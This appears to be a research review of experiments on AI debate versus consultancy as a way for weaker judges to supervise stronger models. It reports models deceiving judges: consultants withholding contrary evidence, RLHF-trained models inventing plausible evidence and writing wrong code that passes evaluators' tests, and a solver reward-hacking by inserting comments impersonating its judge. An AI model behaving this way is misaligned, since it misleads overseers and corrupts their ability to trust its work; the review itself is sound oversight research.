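The trials before the main test all used GPT-4 models, so they provide a rough check on the effect of selection alone. In the first trial, the debaters wrote one argument per round with no selection. Later trials used best-of-4, critiques or both. Static debate accuracy stayed between 86% and 92% across these trials, and was 88% with the heavily optimised debaters of the main test. There is therefore no sign that more selection helped human judges.

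This check is too coarse to rule out a benefit. Each trial used new questions, and the researchers changed prompts, word limits and preference models along the way. The tournament results suggest that going from best-of-4 to best-of-16 would raise accuracy by three points at most, which is too small to detect here. A proper test would have people judge several versions of one model on the same questions.

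Debate beat consultancy in every trial that included both, even the first. Michael and colleagues had found no such difference with GPT-4 debaters, so Khan and colleagues' prompts and format may have helped debate more than selection did.

### Why judges chose the wrong answer

Judges picked the wrong answer 161 times in the main test, in 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates. For each wrong verdict, Khan and colleagues read the transcript, the judge's explanation and the relevant part of the story, then recorded the causes. The table shows the most common ones. A verdict could have several causes, so the columns don't add up to 100%.

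| Cause | Wrong verdicts in consultancy | Wrong verdicts in debate |
|---|---|---|
| Judge couldn't get the key evidence out of an incorrect consultant | 74% | not applicable |
| Model with the correct answer chose poor quotations | 13% | 67% |
| Correct debater didn't respond adequately to its opponent | not applicable | 26% |
| Quotations could hardly show that the answer was correct | 5% | 26% |
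| Judge misread the transcript or missed key evidence | 11% | 25% |
| Story only implied the correct answer | 4% | 14% |

In two-thirds of the debates that judges decided wrongly, the debater arguing for the correct answer had chosen poor quotations, often missing a passage that clearly proved its answer or disproved a claim by its opponent. Debaters also repeated quotations from earlier rounds when they could have offered new ones.

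Khan and colleagues concluded that the debaters limited accuracy more than the judges did. The judges would probably have used better quotations if the debaters had supplied them, since 13 of the 16 who answered a survey during the trials said they relied mostly on quotations. Judges reached the wrong verdict in 12% of debates, and poor evidence contributed to 67% of those errors, or about 8% of all verdicts. If better evidence had corrected all of these, accuracy would have risen from 88% to about 96%.

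Selection alone may not produce that gain. The preference model picks the best of 16 drafts without access to the story, so if every draft leaves out the decisive passage, it can't detect the omission. Finding the passage would take a debater that reads or searches the story better.

The analysis also covers only wrong verdicts, so it doesn't show how many right verdicts depended on the incorrect debater being weak. It shows that the honest side could improve, but not that a stronger debater would improve that side more than the dishonest one.

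The errors in consultancy had a different source. A consultant with the wrong answer quoted passages that seemed to support it and avoided the ones that would have shown it was wrong. Judges asked for contrary evidence and usually didn't get it, but they couldn't tell whether the consultant was withholding it or had the right answer and so had none to give.

### People with beliefs of their own

Khan and colleagues' judges had no opinions about the stories, but people often have opinions about the questions they judge. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues tested debate on true and false claims about COVID-19, such as whether homemade cloth masks filter less well than surgical ones. Half of their 68 judges accepted mainstream views of the disease and half were sceptical. Each judge gave a verdict on a claim, questioned either two debaters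 or one consultant over three rounds, and then gave a final verdict. The debaters and consultants were all copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o and had sources to cite.

Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Debate's final lead of ten points was statistically significant. Among judges with mainstream views, the lead was 15.2 points, because consultancy made them clearly less accurate. Among sceptical judges, it was 4.7 points, which was not significant (*p* = 0.2). The researchers also tested claims about climate change, but only with model judges.

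*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, published in October 2026, deals with less familiar subjects, such as mirror-image molecules and supersonic aircraft. For each subject the researchers wrote pairs of specific statements, one true and one false, and each person judged one pair. The debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, and had no hidden text to quote from. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among the 92 people who read a debate about the statements they had to judge (*p* = 0.028). The 80 people who consulted a single expert didn't improve.

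There are reasons for some caution about these gains. The judges in the debate group happened to start below chance (50%) and finished only modestly above it. Their final accuracy was about nine percentage points higher than the consultancy group's, but the groups were so small that the standard error of that difference is between seven and eight points. The researchers wrote the statements themselves, and no subject experts checked them.

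In both studies, debate helped mainly by keeping judges from abandoning right answers. In the 2026 experiment, 44% of judges who started with the right answer abandoned it after a consultancy, compared with 11% after a debate. Those who started with the wrong answer corrected it about as often with either method, 41% after a consultancy and 35% after a debate. Rahman and colleagues found that 27% to 41% of initially correct answers turned wrong in consultancy, depending on how confident the judge had been, and 12% to 20% in debate. The two methods didn't differ significantly in how often they corrected wrong answers.

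In the 2026 experiment, consultancy also raised judges' average confidence from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale without improving their accuracy. In a debate, when one debater argues against a judge's correct belief, the opponent gives the judge a reason to keep it.

Both studies support debate over consultancy for human judges. But each used a single debating model with fixed settings, so neither can show whether more persuasive debaters help judges more.

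| Study | Accuracy without and with debate | Accuracy without and with consultancy | Did persuasiveness vary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 60% → 88% | 60% → 78% | Yes, but across three base models and different questions |
| Rahman and colleagues | 63% → 70% | 61% → 60% | No |
| *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* | 41% → 58% | 51% → 49% | No |

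The gains from debate were smaller in the two newer studies. One likely reason is that judges in the story experiments knew almost none of the relevant facts and could rely on verified quotations, whereas judges in the newer studies already had beliefs, and the debaters had to change the mistaken ones.

The 2026 researchers suggest a similar reason why debate helped their model judges less. Most of these models probably knew the facts already, so they started with high accuracy and had little to gain. Among the five commercial models judging without being given a starting belief, only OpenAI's GPT-5.2 improved significantly, from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, but that drop wasn't significant. When the researchers instructed the models to start from a particular belief, right or wrong, GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro improved with debate, but Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2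 didn't.

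## Experiments on other tasks and smaller information gaps

The link between persuasive debaters and accurate judges is weaker on other tasks, and it mostly disappears when the judge can see everything the debaters can. But few experiments have varied the debaters' strength on such tasks, and the main one is too small to rule out a modest benefit.

### Debate without a hidden text

In their early trials of debate without a hidden text, Khan and colleagues used GPT-4 as both debaters and the judge on ten benchmarks, including MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering school and university subjects. The judge was usually less accurate after a debate than when the same model answered the question directly. The only exception was TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions.

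The researchers suspected that the questions were too easy, since the model alone scored above 70% on every benchmark. They then tried GPQA, a set of science questions written by specialists, on which GPT-4 scored below 40%, but the debaters seemed to know too little to argue persuasively. In another test, GPT-4 debated before a weaker judge, Claude 2, but on tasks such as MMLU, Claude 2 did no better with the debates than alone.

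Khan and colleagues thought that a judge who knows something about the subject can rely on that knowledge and ignore the debate, whereas a judge who can't see the story has to use what the debaters provide. They also thought that models as weak as Claude 2 weren't good enough at weighing arguments.

The debaters also often conceded on these tasks. It is hard to write a convincing proof of a wrong answer to a mathematics question, and they would give up or point out the errors in their own arguments. Rewriting the prompts didn't stop this. Concessions help the judge, so they can't explain why it failed to improve, but they make these tasks poor tests of persuasion. A long story, by contrast, usually contains passages that seem to support the wrong answer, so both debaters have something to argue with.

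None of these trials varied how persuasive the debaters were, so they show that debate didn't help on some tasks, but not whether more persuasive debaters would have made it helpful.

### Nine tasks

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a much larger test, with 128 questions from each of nine tasks and about five million model calls. Gemini Pro 1.5 was the debater. The judges were Gemini Pro 1.5 itself, Gemini Pro 1.0, GPT-3.5 and Gemma 7B, a small open model.

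| Tasks | Hidden from the judge | Judge accuracy with debate, compared with answering alone |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY stories, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles), GPQA with expert explanations | The article or explanation | Higher, except with Gemma 7B |
| MMLU, TruthfulQA, GPQA, GSM8K (school mathematics), PrOntoQA (logic puzzles) | Nothing | Higher with GPT-3.5 (*p* = 0.037), not significantly different with Gemini Pro 1.0 (*p* = 0.1), lower with Gemini Pro 1.5 and Gemma 7B |
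| MMMU (university-level questions with images) | Nothing | Not significantly different (*p* = 0.11) |

The benefit of debate on QuALITY therefore extends to other tasks with a hidden text and to a different set of models. Even on those tasks, every judge did better when it could read the article.

The tasks in the middle row come closer to supervising a system that reasons better than its supervisor. We learn little about that situation from two of the four judges, because Gemini Pro 1.5 was judging copies of itself and Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow the arguments. With the other two judges, debate helped slightly or not at all.

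Kenton and colleagues thought the judges' training might be partly responsible, because developers train models to answer questions far more than to judge debates. Asking the judges to reason step by step before giving a verdict either left their accuracy unchanged or lowered it. The researchers suspected that weaker judges were replacing the debaters' reasoning with their own worse reasoning. This fits Khan and colleagues' idea that a judge can ignore the debate.

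The team also read 24 debates that Gemini Pro 1.5 had judged wrongly. In 11 of the 12 from PrOntoQA, the judge made a logical error, often after the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument. Half of the 12 errors on TruthfulQA came from an ambiguous question. Poor arguing by the honest debater was the main cause in only three of the 24. Better debaters could have prevented many of the errors that people made about stories, where the honest side often quoted poorly. They could do less for a judge who hears the right objection but fails to follow it.

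### Persuasiveness across tasks

In a separate test of persuasiveness, Kenton and colleagues used five debaters: Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0, Gemini Pro 1.5 and Gemini Pro 1.5 with best-of-4. Each debater wrote only an opening argument. Gemini Pro 1.5 judged 512 sampled cross-play pairings, spread equally over the tasks.

They fitted Elo ratings much as Khan and colleagues had, but used 500 instead of 400 in the formula. A 100-point lead therefore predicts a 61% win rate rather than the usual 64%, so point gaps in the two studies aren't directly comparable.

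All five debaters had higher ratings when arguing for correct answers than for incorrect ones. On tasks with a hidden text, judge accuracy rose with the debater's rating, and the truth advantage seemed to grow slightly. On tasks without one, ratings and judge accuracy varied less between debaters, and the truth advantage showed no clear trend. Results with Gemini Pro 1.0 as judge were broadly similar. The researchers called the overall evidence weakly positive for debate and warned that the stronger trend on QuALITY might not carry over reliably to other tasks.

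The lack of a trend on the other tasks is hard to interpret. It could mean that persuasive debaters don't help, or that none of the debaters was persuasive enough for the experiment to show a benefit. If the judge mostly answers from its own knowledge, no debater can sway it much, so the persuasiveness ratings end up close together and any effect on accuracy is hard to see.

The sample was also small. Three of the five debaters can't read images, so the 512 pairings probably covered only the eight text tasks, with 64 from each. The three tasks with a hidden text would then have 192 pairings, or about 19 for each of the ten possible match-ups. If each pairing was a single debate, a win rate near 50% for one match-up would have a standard error of about 11 percentage points. Khan and colleagues' tournament had 23,280 debates, all on one task. Fitting a single rating to all of a debater's matches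 reduces the uncertainty, but not enough to detect small differences in the truth advantage.

The shorter format is a less likely explanation for the weaker trend, since extra rounds hadn't helped model judges in either team's debates.

### Why best-of-4 didn't raise accuracy

The test included Gemini Pro 1.5 both with and without best-of-4 selection, so comparing the two versions removes differences between base models. Best-of-4 seemed to raise its rating but didn't significantly raise judge accuracy. Switching from best-of-4 to a single argument did not substantially lower accuracy in the main experiments either. Kenton and colleagues considered this a mildly negative sign for training debaters, because best-of-N is meant to approximate training.

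Kenton and colleagues had the debating model pick the most persuasive of its four drafts, instead of scoring each draft against a dummy reply as Khan and colleagues did. They did this partly because they had no access to the model's log probabilities. They also thought it more principled to compare real arguments with one another, and expected the debating model to be the strongest judge available.

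A mismatch between the selecting model and the judge could matter in the main experiments, where Gemini Pro 1.5 selected arguments for judges that were often other models. Khan and colleagues found that accuracy rose less when the two didn't match. But Gemini Pro 1.5 filled both roles in the persuasiveness test, so a mismatch can't explain the result there, and the rise in rating suggests that its selections did persuade the judge.

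A simpler explanation is that four drafts are too few to produce a detectable gain. In Khan and colleagues' tournament, going from one argument to best-of-4 added 49 points to GPT-4-Turbo's rating. If the truth advantage grew by the same amount, from 150 points to 199, accuracy would rise from 70% to 76% under the Elo formula. With 384 questions (128 for each of three tasks), the standard error of a difference between two conditions is about three percentage points. The experiment might have missed even this gain, and would probably have missed one half the size. The null result therefore doesn't contradict the original finding, but it gives developers no reason to expect much from choosing among so few drafts.

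### School mathematics

Two sets of experiments on GSM8K, which consists of word problems in school mathematics, reached opposite conclusions about persuasiveness.

The earlier set combined 100 questions with generated wrong answers and false proofs, giving each question two options. Seven models each debated every other in single-turn debates: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3 8B and two sizes of Llama 2. The judges were GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 7B. The researchers computed the debaters' Elo ratings using Kenton and colleagues' method. Debate beat consultancy only slightly and didn't consistently beat the judge answering alone. Judge accuracy didn't rise with the debaters' ratings.

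These ratings seem to have measured something other than mathematical ability. All four judges rated GPT-3.5 Turbo above GPT-4o, a newer and stronger model. The judges also seemed to favour related models, since the two GPT judges ranked Llama 2 7B last and the two Llama judges ranked GPT-4o last. If the judges rewarded familiar style, choosing the highest-rated debater would not have given them better mathematics.

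The later experiments in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) used a version of the same code. GPT-4o-mini judged 100 questions. The debaters were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3 without one. The calculator gave some debaters a tool that the judge lacked.

They measured how well a method rewards honesty with the agent score difference:

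agent score difference = log(*p*ᶜ) − log(*p*ᴵ)

Here *p*ᶜ is the judge's probability for the correct answer when the agent argues for it, and *p*ᴵ is the judge's probability for the incorrect answer when the agent argues for that answer. If the judge believes an honest agent with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference in log probabilities is about 0.29. The agent's expected score replaces the Elo rating. It is the average of the two log probabilities, weighted by how often the agent would argue for each answer.

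In debate, agents with higher expected scores had larger score differences. The researchers described this as reproducing Khan and colleagues' result. Consultancy showed no significant trend, and judges did worse with it than when they answered alone. The upward trend did appear when the judge saw a single argument and asked no questions, so the researchers suspected that conversation with the adviser made the judge easier to manipulate.

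The trend in debate is weaker evidence than it looks because both quantities come from the same verdicts. When a debater argues against a copy of itself, *p*ᴵ is 1 − *p*ᶜ, so both quantities depend only on *p*ᶜ. The table shows how they change as the judge becomes more confident in the correct answer.

| *p*ᶜ | Agent score difference | Expected score if the agent always takes the better-paid side | Expected score if a coin toss assigns the side |
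|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41 | −0.51 | −0.71 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | −0.11 | −1.20 |

If the agent favours the higher-scoring side, as in the researchers' preferred weighting, the expected score and the score difference automatically rise together. If it chooses by coin toss, they move in opposite directions. The experiments used a related scoring rule that follows the same pattern. An Elo rating avoids this problem because it comes from matches against other debaters. The two sets of experiments therefore provide little support for a link between persuasiveness and accuracy in mathematics.

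### More capable debaters

Other studies have compared stronger and weaker models as debaters without measuring how persuasive they are against one another. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) treated debate as a contest between the judge and the debaters, which the judge wins by identifying the correct side. They rated each model separately as a judge and as a debater, then compared both ratings with its general ability. They measured general ability by the model's score on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two chatbots' answers.

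On TruthfulQA, more able models were better judges, but debaters' ratings stayed flat. QuALITY and PrOntoQA gave similar results, while on BoolQ both ratings were mostly flat. A flat debater rating means that a given judge is about as accurate with strong debaters as with weak ones. Engels and colleagues found this encouraging because more capable debaters didn't overwhelm the judge. But if ability helped the honest side more than the dishonest one, the judge would win more often against able debaters, and their ratings would fall. They did not fall, even on QuALITY, where Khan and colleagues had found a benefit from persuasiveness. Both findings can be true, because Chatbot Arena voters reward many qualities besides winning debates.

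Rahman and colleagues also varied model strength, using claims about COVID-19 and climate change. GPT-4o judged more accurately with a strong consultant than with a weak one, while Qwen 2.5 7B, a much smaller judge, was equally swayed by both. Debate gave steadier results with either judge, although GPT-4o's accuracy depended on whether the correct debater spoke first. Khan and colleagues, by contrast, found that more persuasive consultants made judges less accurate. They had made consultants more persuasive partly by selecting among their arguments, whereas a more capable model may also know more.

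### Critics of code and logic puzzles

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* gives the clearest account of when an opponent helps a judge who can see the whole problem. The researchers used 976 competitive programming problems and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, which require inferring a rule from examples and producing an exact grid. A strong model, the proposer, wrote a solution and defended it. A copy of the same model, the critic, decided whether the solution was right and argued for that view. A weaker model then judged the solution. The consultancy condition had no critic, and the proposer defended its own solution rather than a randomly assigned one.

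The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. They also reviewed transcripts of correct verdicts to see how often the judge had checked the solution itself.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 from debate, in points | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
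|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped in the three pairings where the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In these pairings, the judge kept checking the work after the critic spoke and became about as accurate as the critic. It also approved fewer wrong solutions, which matters for training because approval rewards the mistake. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge. These judges checked less once a critic was present and tended to summarise the critic's claims.

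Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. The two conditions always held or failed together, so the experiment can't show which matters more. The three successful pairings were also the most capable overall. In the other two, the experiment could have missed gains as large as three to five points.

The first result in the table depends partly on the judge's instructions. With a simpler prompt, the judge did better in consultancy, and debate's lead shrank from 14.0 points to 7.3. Replacing the judge with Qwen3.5-122B reduced the lead to 3.3 points. The score with debate hardly changed (0.833 with the weaker judge, 0.837 with the stronger), while consultancy rose from 0.692 to 0.805. The critic therefore provided an ability that the weaker judge lacked, much as a debater provides passages from a hidden story. Adding a second consultant with its own solution made no significant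 difference to one judge and made the other worse.

In the three successful pairings, judges gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases with or without the rebuttals. Rebuttals did help in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), where training used a deliberately weakened AI judge. A critique raised accuracy, and letting the proposer reply raised it further, nearly to the level achieved with the standard judge and a critique alone. Rebuttals may matter more for weaker judges, or during training, when debaters can learn to use them.

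The code and logic experiments didn't select critics for persuasiveness, but they suggest when doing so would be safe. Selecting for wins should favour accurate critics if the judge checks their claims, because a critic then wins mainly by making claims that survive checking, but it may favour critics that merely sound right if the judge only summarises. On QuALITY, the quote tool did part of the checking for the judge, which may be why persuasiveness and accuracy rose together most clearly there.

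A persuasiveness rating doesn't distinguish these two situations because it measures only whom the judge believed. The researchers recommend testing beforehand whether the critic classifies answers better than the judge and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. Developers would still need an answer key for at least a sample of similar questions to run the first test and find out whether persuasiveness is worth optimising.

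## Experiments that train models to win debates

Developers who want persuasive debaters would probably train them, and a trained debater may affect judges differently from one that picks the best of its own drafts. On the reading task, training a debater to win raised judge accuracy by a few points. In longer training on mathematics, debate kept the judge from getting worse but didn't make it better.

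### What selection leaves out

Best-of-N can make any particular argument at most *N* times as likely. If a model would use some trick in one draft out of 10,000, best-of-16 makes it use the trick in at most 16 debates out of 10,000. Training instead changes the model itself. After each batch of debates, the arguments that won become more likely, so the next batch contains more of them and more variations on them. A rare strategy that wins debates, whether finding the decisive quotation or bluffing, can become the model's usual one.

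A long training run can also find and refine arguments that exploit a quirk of the judge, which seldom turn up when a selector reads only 16 drafts. Over many updates, a model could lose the reluctance to lie that makes false answers harder for it to defend. Its opponent changes too, since both sides are usually the same model. This could help the opponent expose new tricks as they appear, or it could produce the cycles between honesty and lying that Irving and colleagues feared.

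In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) tried to bring selection closer to training. They nested one best-of-N search inside another, so that selection on one side takes account of selection on the other. They regard good results from this method as necessary but not sufficient evidence for training. Adding a critic improved accuracy, but optimising the critic against the other side added little.

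### Early training attempts

Khan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo only to imitate the winning side of human debates, and did not train it on its own wins and losses. They tested it on magazine articles short enough for it to read in full, and hoped to repeat the experiment with stronger models that could read full stories.

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) used reinforcement learning instead. Versions of Claude 2 argued about QuALITY passages that the judge couldn't see, and a program checked their quotations. Each side wrote a single argument without seeing the other's, because earlier debaters at Anthropic had failed to engage with their opponents over several rounds.

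The judge's verdict set the reward:

reward for debater A = log(*p*ᴬ ÷ *p*ᴮ)

Here *p*ᴬ and *p*ᴮ are the judge's probabilities for the two answers, and debater B's reward is the negative of debater A's. If the judge gives A's answer 80%, A's reward is about 1.39 and B's is about −1.39. Radhakrishnan first added a second reward from a model that scored each argument's general quality, but found it unnecessary.

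The debaters' Elo ratings rose with training, and rose further when best-of-N was added. Judge accuracy also rose, but Radhakrishnan was training the judge at the same time, using the correct answers to 1,586 questions. The table shows accuracy on 500 other questions, averaged over all the debaters.

| Training step of the judge | Judge reading both arguments | Judge seeing only the question and answers |
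|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% |

Each row covers the same set of debaters, so the rise comes from the judge. With the judge held fixed, stronger debaters had no strong effect on its accuracy. Radhakrishnan attributed this to the limited ability of the models of the time and didn't consider it serious evidence against debate.

### Training against a fixed judge

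Arnesen and colleagues kept the judge fixed while they trained the debaters. They considered their experiment the first in which training models to win debates made a judge more accurate.

Their debater was a version of Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, adapted to read long texts. They first trained it to imitate 2,574 debate speeches, most by Khan and colleagues' GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-32 and the rest by Michael and colleagues' human debaters. The debates had two rounds. In the first, the two sides gave their speeches without seeing each other's, and in the second, each could reply.

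The judge was a fine-tuned version of GPT-4-Turbo. The standard version gave overconfident probabilities, which make a poor training reward, and it agreed with consultants 72% of the time even before they were trained. The researchers fine-tuned it on 1,611 transcripts, about half debates and half consultancies, to predict human judges' verdicts and confidence levels. About one in ten of those verdicts was wrong. The resulting judge was more accurate and better calibrated than the standard version.

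Training then used direct preference optimization (DPO). In its usual form, DPO takes pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one marked as better, and makes the model more likely to write the better one. A penalty stops it from drifting too far from its starting point. Marking one speech as simply better throws away information when the judge has reported how much better it was, so the researchers set a target that depends on the gap:

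target preference for speech 1 = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*γ*(*C*₁ − *C*₂)))

*C*₁ and *C*₂ are the judge's confidence in the debater's answer at the end of the debate if the debater gives speech 1 or speech 2, respectively, and *γ* is 7 for debate. If *C*₁ is 80% and *C*₂ is 60%, the target is about 80%. If *C*₁ is only 62%, the target falls to about 53%. In a trial, this reward beat ordinary DPO and two other versions, one based on the logarithm of the judge's confidence and the other on its odds.

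The pairs came from debates in which the model faced a copy of itself:

1. The researchers pick one debater as the target, and it writes two opening speeches. Its opponent writes one.
2. The debate splits into two versions, one for each opening. In each version, the target writes two second speeches.
3. The judge scores the four finished transcripts.
4. Each second speech gets the score of its own transcript. Each opening speech gets the average of the two transcripts that contain it.

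The researchers ran one debate for each side of 1,252 questions. Each debate yielded three pairs, for a total of 7,512. They then repeated the process with the improved model and trained again on all the pairs collected so far. The reward did not use the answer key.

The researchers saved copies of the model, called checkpoints, at different points in the final stage of training and tested them on 433 new questions. The starting model had an estimated 31% chance of beating an average checkpoint, and the fully trained model had a 67% chance. In direct matches, the trained model beat the starting model 82.5% of the time. Judge accuracy rose along with win rate and ended four percentage points higher (*p* < 10⁻⁶).

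That *p*-value suggests more precision than a test of 433 questions would allow on its own. With that many questions, the standard error of the difference between two separate accuracy figures near 77% is almost three points, so the calculation must also use the other checkpoints or compare results question by question. The *p*-value doesn't cover variation between training runs, but a separate model trained for one-round debates showed a similar rise, which makes a fluke less likely.

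The gain in accuracy is small for such a large increase in persuasiveness. Winning 82.5% of matches corresponds to a lead of about 269 Elo points. If accuracy rose from 75% to 79%, the advantage of arguing for the correct answer grew by only about 39 points. A model that gained 289 points when defending correct answers and 249 when defending incorrect ones would fit both figures. These estimates are rough because the researchers counted wins after averaging over both sides of a question, but they suggest that training improved the model's defense of wrong answers almost as much as its defense of right ones.

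Accuracy also rose on questions that the debater tended to get wrong. The researchers asked the starting model which answer it would prefer to defend, and it chose correctly 66% of the time. The link between win rate and accuracy was significant both for the questions where it chose correctly and for the rest (*p* < 10⁻⁴ each). If training had helped only where the model already preferred the right answer, debate would be less useful for harder problems.

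### Trained consultants

Arnesen and colleagues trained consultants in the same way but without an opponent, using the judge's confidence as the reward. The judge accepted the starting consultant's answer 36% of the time and the fully trained consultant's answer about half the time. The judge's accuracy showed no relationship with the consultant's skill.

Khan and colleagues found that accuracy fell as consultants became more persuasive. The difference probably comes from the judge. Theirs accepted the strongest consultants' answers more than 90% of the time, which forces accuracy down towards 50%. Accuracy isn't limited in this way when a judge accepts only half of the answers it is given.

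The researchers also tested the trained consultants in ensembled and double consultancy, the two formats that let the judge weigh both answers. The figures below are averages over all checkpoints.

| Method | All questions | Questions where the starting model preferred the right answer | Questions where it preferred the wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
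| Double consultancy | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Most of debate's nine-point lead over a single consultant therefore comes from hearing a case for each answer. Judging the two cases separately closes four points of the gap, and reading them together closes three more. That leaves two points for rebuttal and training against an opponent to explain. However, neither consultancy format that presented both sides showed accuracy rising with the consultant's skill, so there was no sign that more training would improve their scores.

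The one-round experiments separate the effect of training from the effect of rebuttal. Neither model can reply to the other in a one-round debate, so it looks exactly like double consultancy to the judge, and the only difference is what the models were rewarded for. Judges were about equally accurate in both settings at the start of training. From the halfway point, every debate checkpoint led to more accurate verdicts than every consultancy checkpoint, and all but one of the comparisons were statistically significant. Training against an opponent improved the arguments even when the debaters never answered each other.

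### More informative arguments

The speeches changed in ways that would help an honest judge. By the end of training, the debater's speeches contained 96% more quoted words than at the start. The consultant's speeches contained 70% fewer, although that drop was barely statistically significant. In the consultant's second speech, 98% of the quotations repeated ones from its first, even though its instructions had asked for new material.

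Arnesen and colleagues then showed the speeches to GPT-4o, which had not been fine-tuned for judging and had played no part in the training. Its preferences had a correlation of 0.98 with the trained judge's when comparing debaters, but only 0.51 when comparing consultants. The consultants seem to have learned partly what worked on the trained judge, while the debaters learned things that persuade judges more generally.

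The presence of an opponent would explain both results. Repeating a claim without evidence may persuade a judge who hears nothing else, but it looks weak beside a speech full of verified quotations. As in the tournament, the gain may depend on the quote tool, and the experiment doesn't show what models would learn from the same training in debates without evidence that the judge can check.

### Training for approval without an opponent

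Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how training a model for approval alone affects real people. Llama 2 7B read a QuALITY passage, chose one of two answers and argued for it. They trained it against a reward model that imitated human judgements, based on either the verdicts from Khan and colleagues' experiments or votes from Chatbot Arena. They also rewarded a code model for passing the two simplest tests of each program, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

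Human evaluators then had three minutes to check an answer against the passage, or ten minutes to check a program. The table shows how often they were wrong and how often they approved an incorrect output.

| Task and source of reward | Evaluators' error rate, before → after training | Incorrect outputs approved, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, verdicts on arguments about the stories | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
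| QuALITY, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training raised evaluators' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but hardly made the models more correct. With the first reward, evaluators did worse than guessing. The trained model became better at inventing plausible evidence, picking out convenient passages and keeping a false argument consistent. The code model wrote programs that were harder to read and that passed the evaluators' own tests despite being wrong. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models became more correct and misled evaluators far less often, so the original reward caused the problem.

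Like Arnesen and colleagues, Wen and colleagues used QuALITY questions with two answers, judgements collected by Khan and colleagues, and small Llama models that had first imitated debaters from Michael and colleagues' data. But the evaluators could read the passage, if only briefly, while the judge in debate training could not. Wen and colleagues' model also chose its own answer, whereas a consultant has to defend the one it is given. Their results show that training for approval can lead a model to mislead people about these stories. They don't show that a debate would have prevented this, because no condition included an opponent.

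The model in this study could choose its answer, which makes the setup closer to Roger's open consultancy. He expected a model rewarded for being convincing to move towards true answers because they are easier to defend, but this model barely did. Roger might reply that the reward came from a model imitating people, not from careful judges, and that the relevant test would use a stronger judge.

### Longer training on mathematics

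In work from 2026, the main measure is often the trained model's accuracy, since debate is meant to improve the model as well as the verdicts. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports the most extensive experiment. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model replaces the human raters. Reward hacking means earning reward by exploiting the judge's mistakes.

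Researchers at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed. In the baseline, the model wrote a solution, the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was right, and the model's reward was the share of votes in its favour. In debate, a copy of the model criticised the solution before the judge voted, and the copy's reward was the share of votes against the answer. The researchers did not assign the solver wrong answers to defend.

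Without a critic, the judge grew steadily worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then declined. One of the solver's tricks was to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the critic. These comments appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

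With a critic, the judge's reliability stayed level for much longer, and the solver kept its accuracy after peaking at 74.7%. The baseline peaked at 72.6% and a model trained on the answer key at 77.3%, so debate recovered about 45% of the gap between them. The researchers estimated a 99.87% probability that debate's peak was truly higher than the baseline's, but acknowledged this was overconfident because they had counted several attempts at the same question as independent. They thought the stability mattered more than the two extra points, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

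Judge accuracy did not keep rising throughout training, and the solver's accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through. To see whether both sides were still improving and cancelling out each other's gains, the researchers matched solvers and critics from slightly different points in training. Later solvers beat earlier critics more often until about the 40% mark, and critics improved until about 25%. After those points, neither improved consistently.

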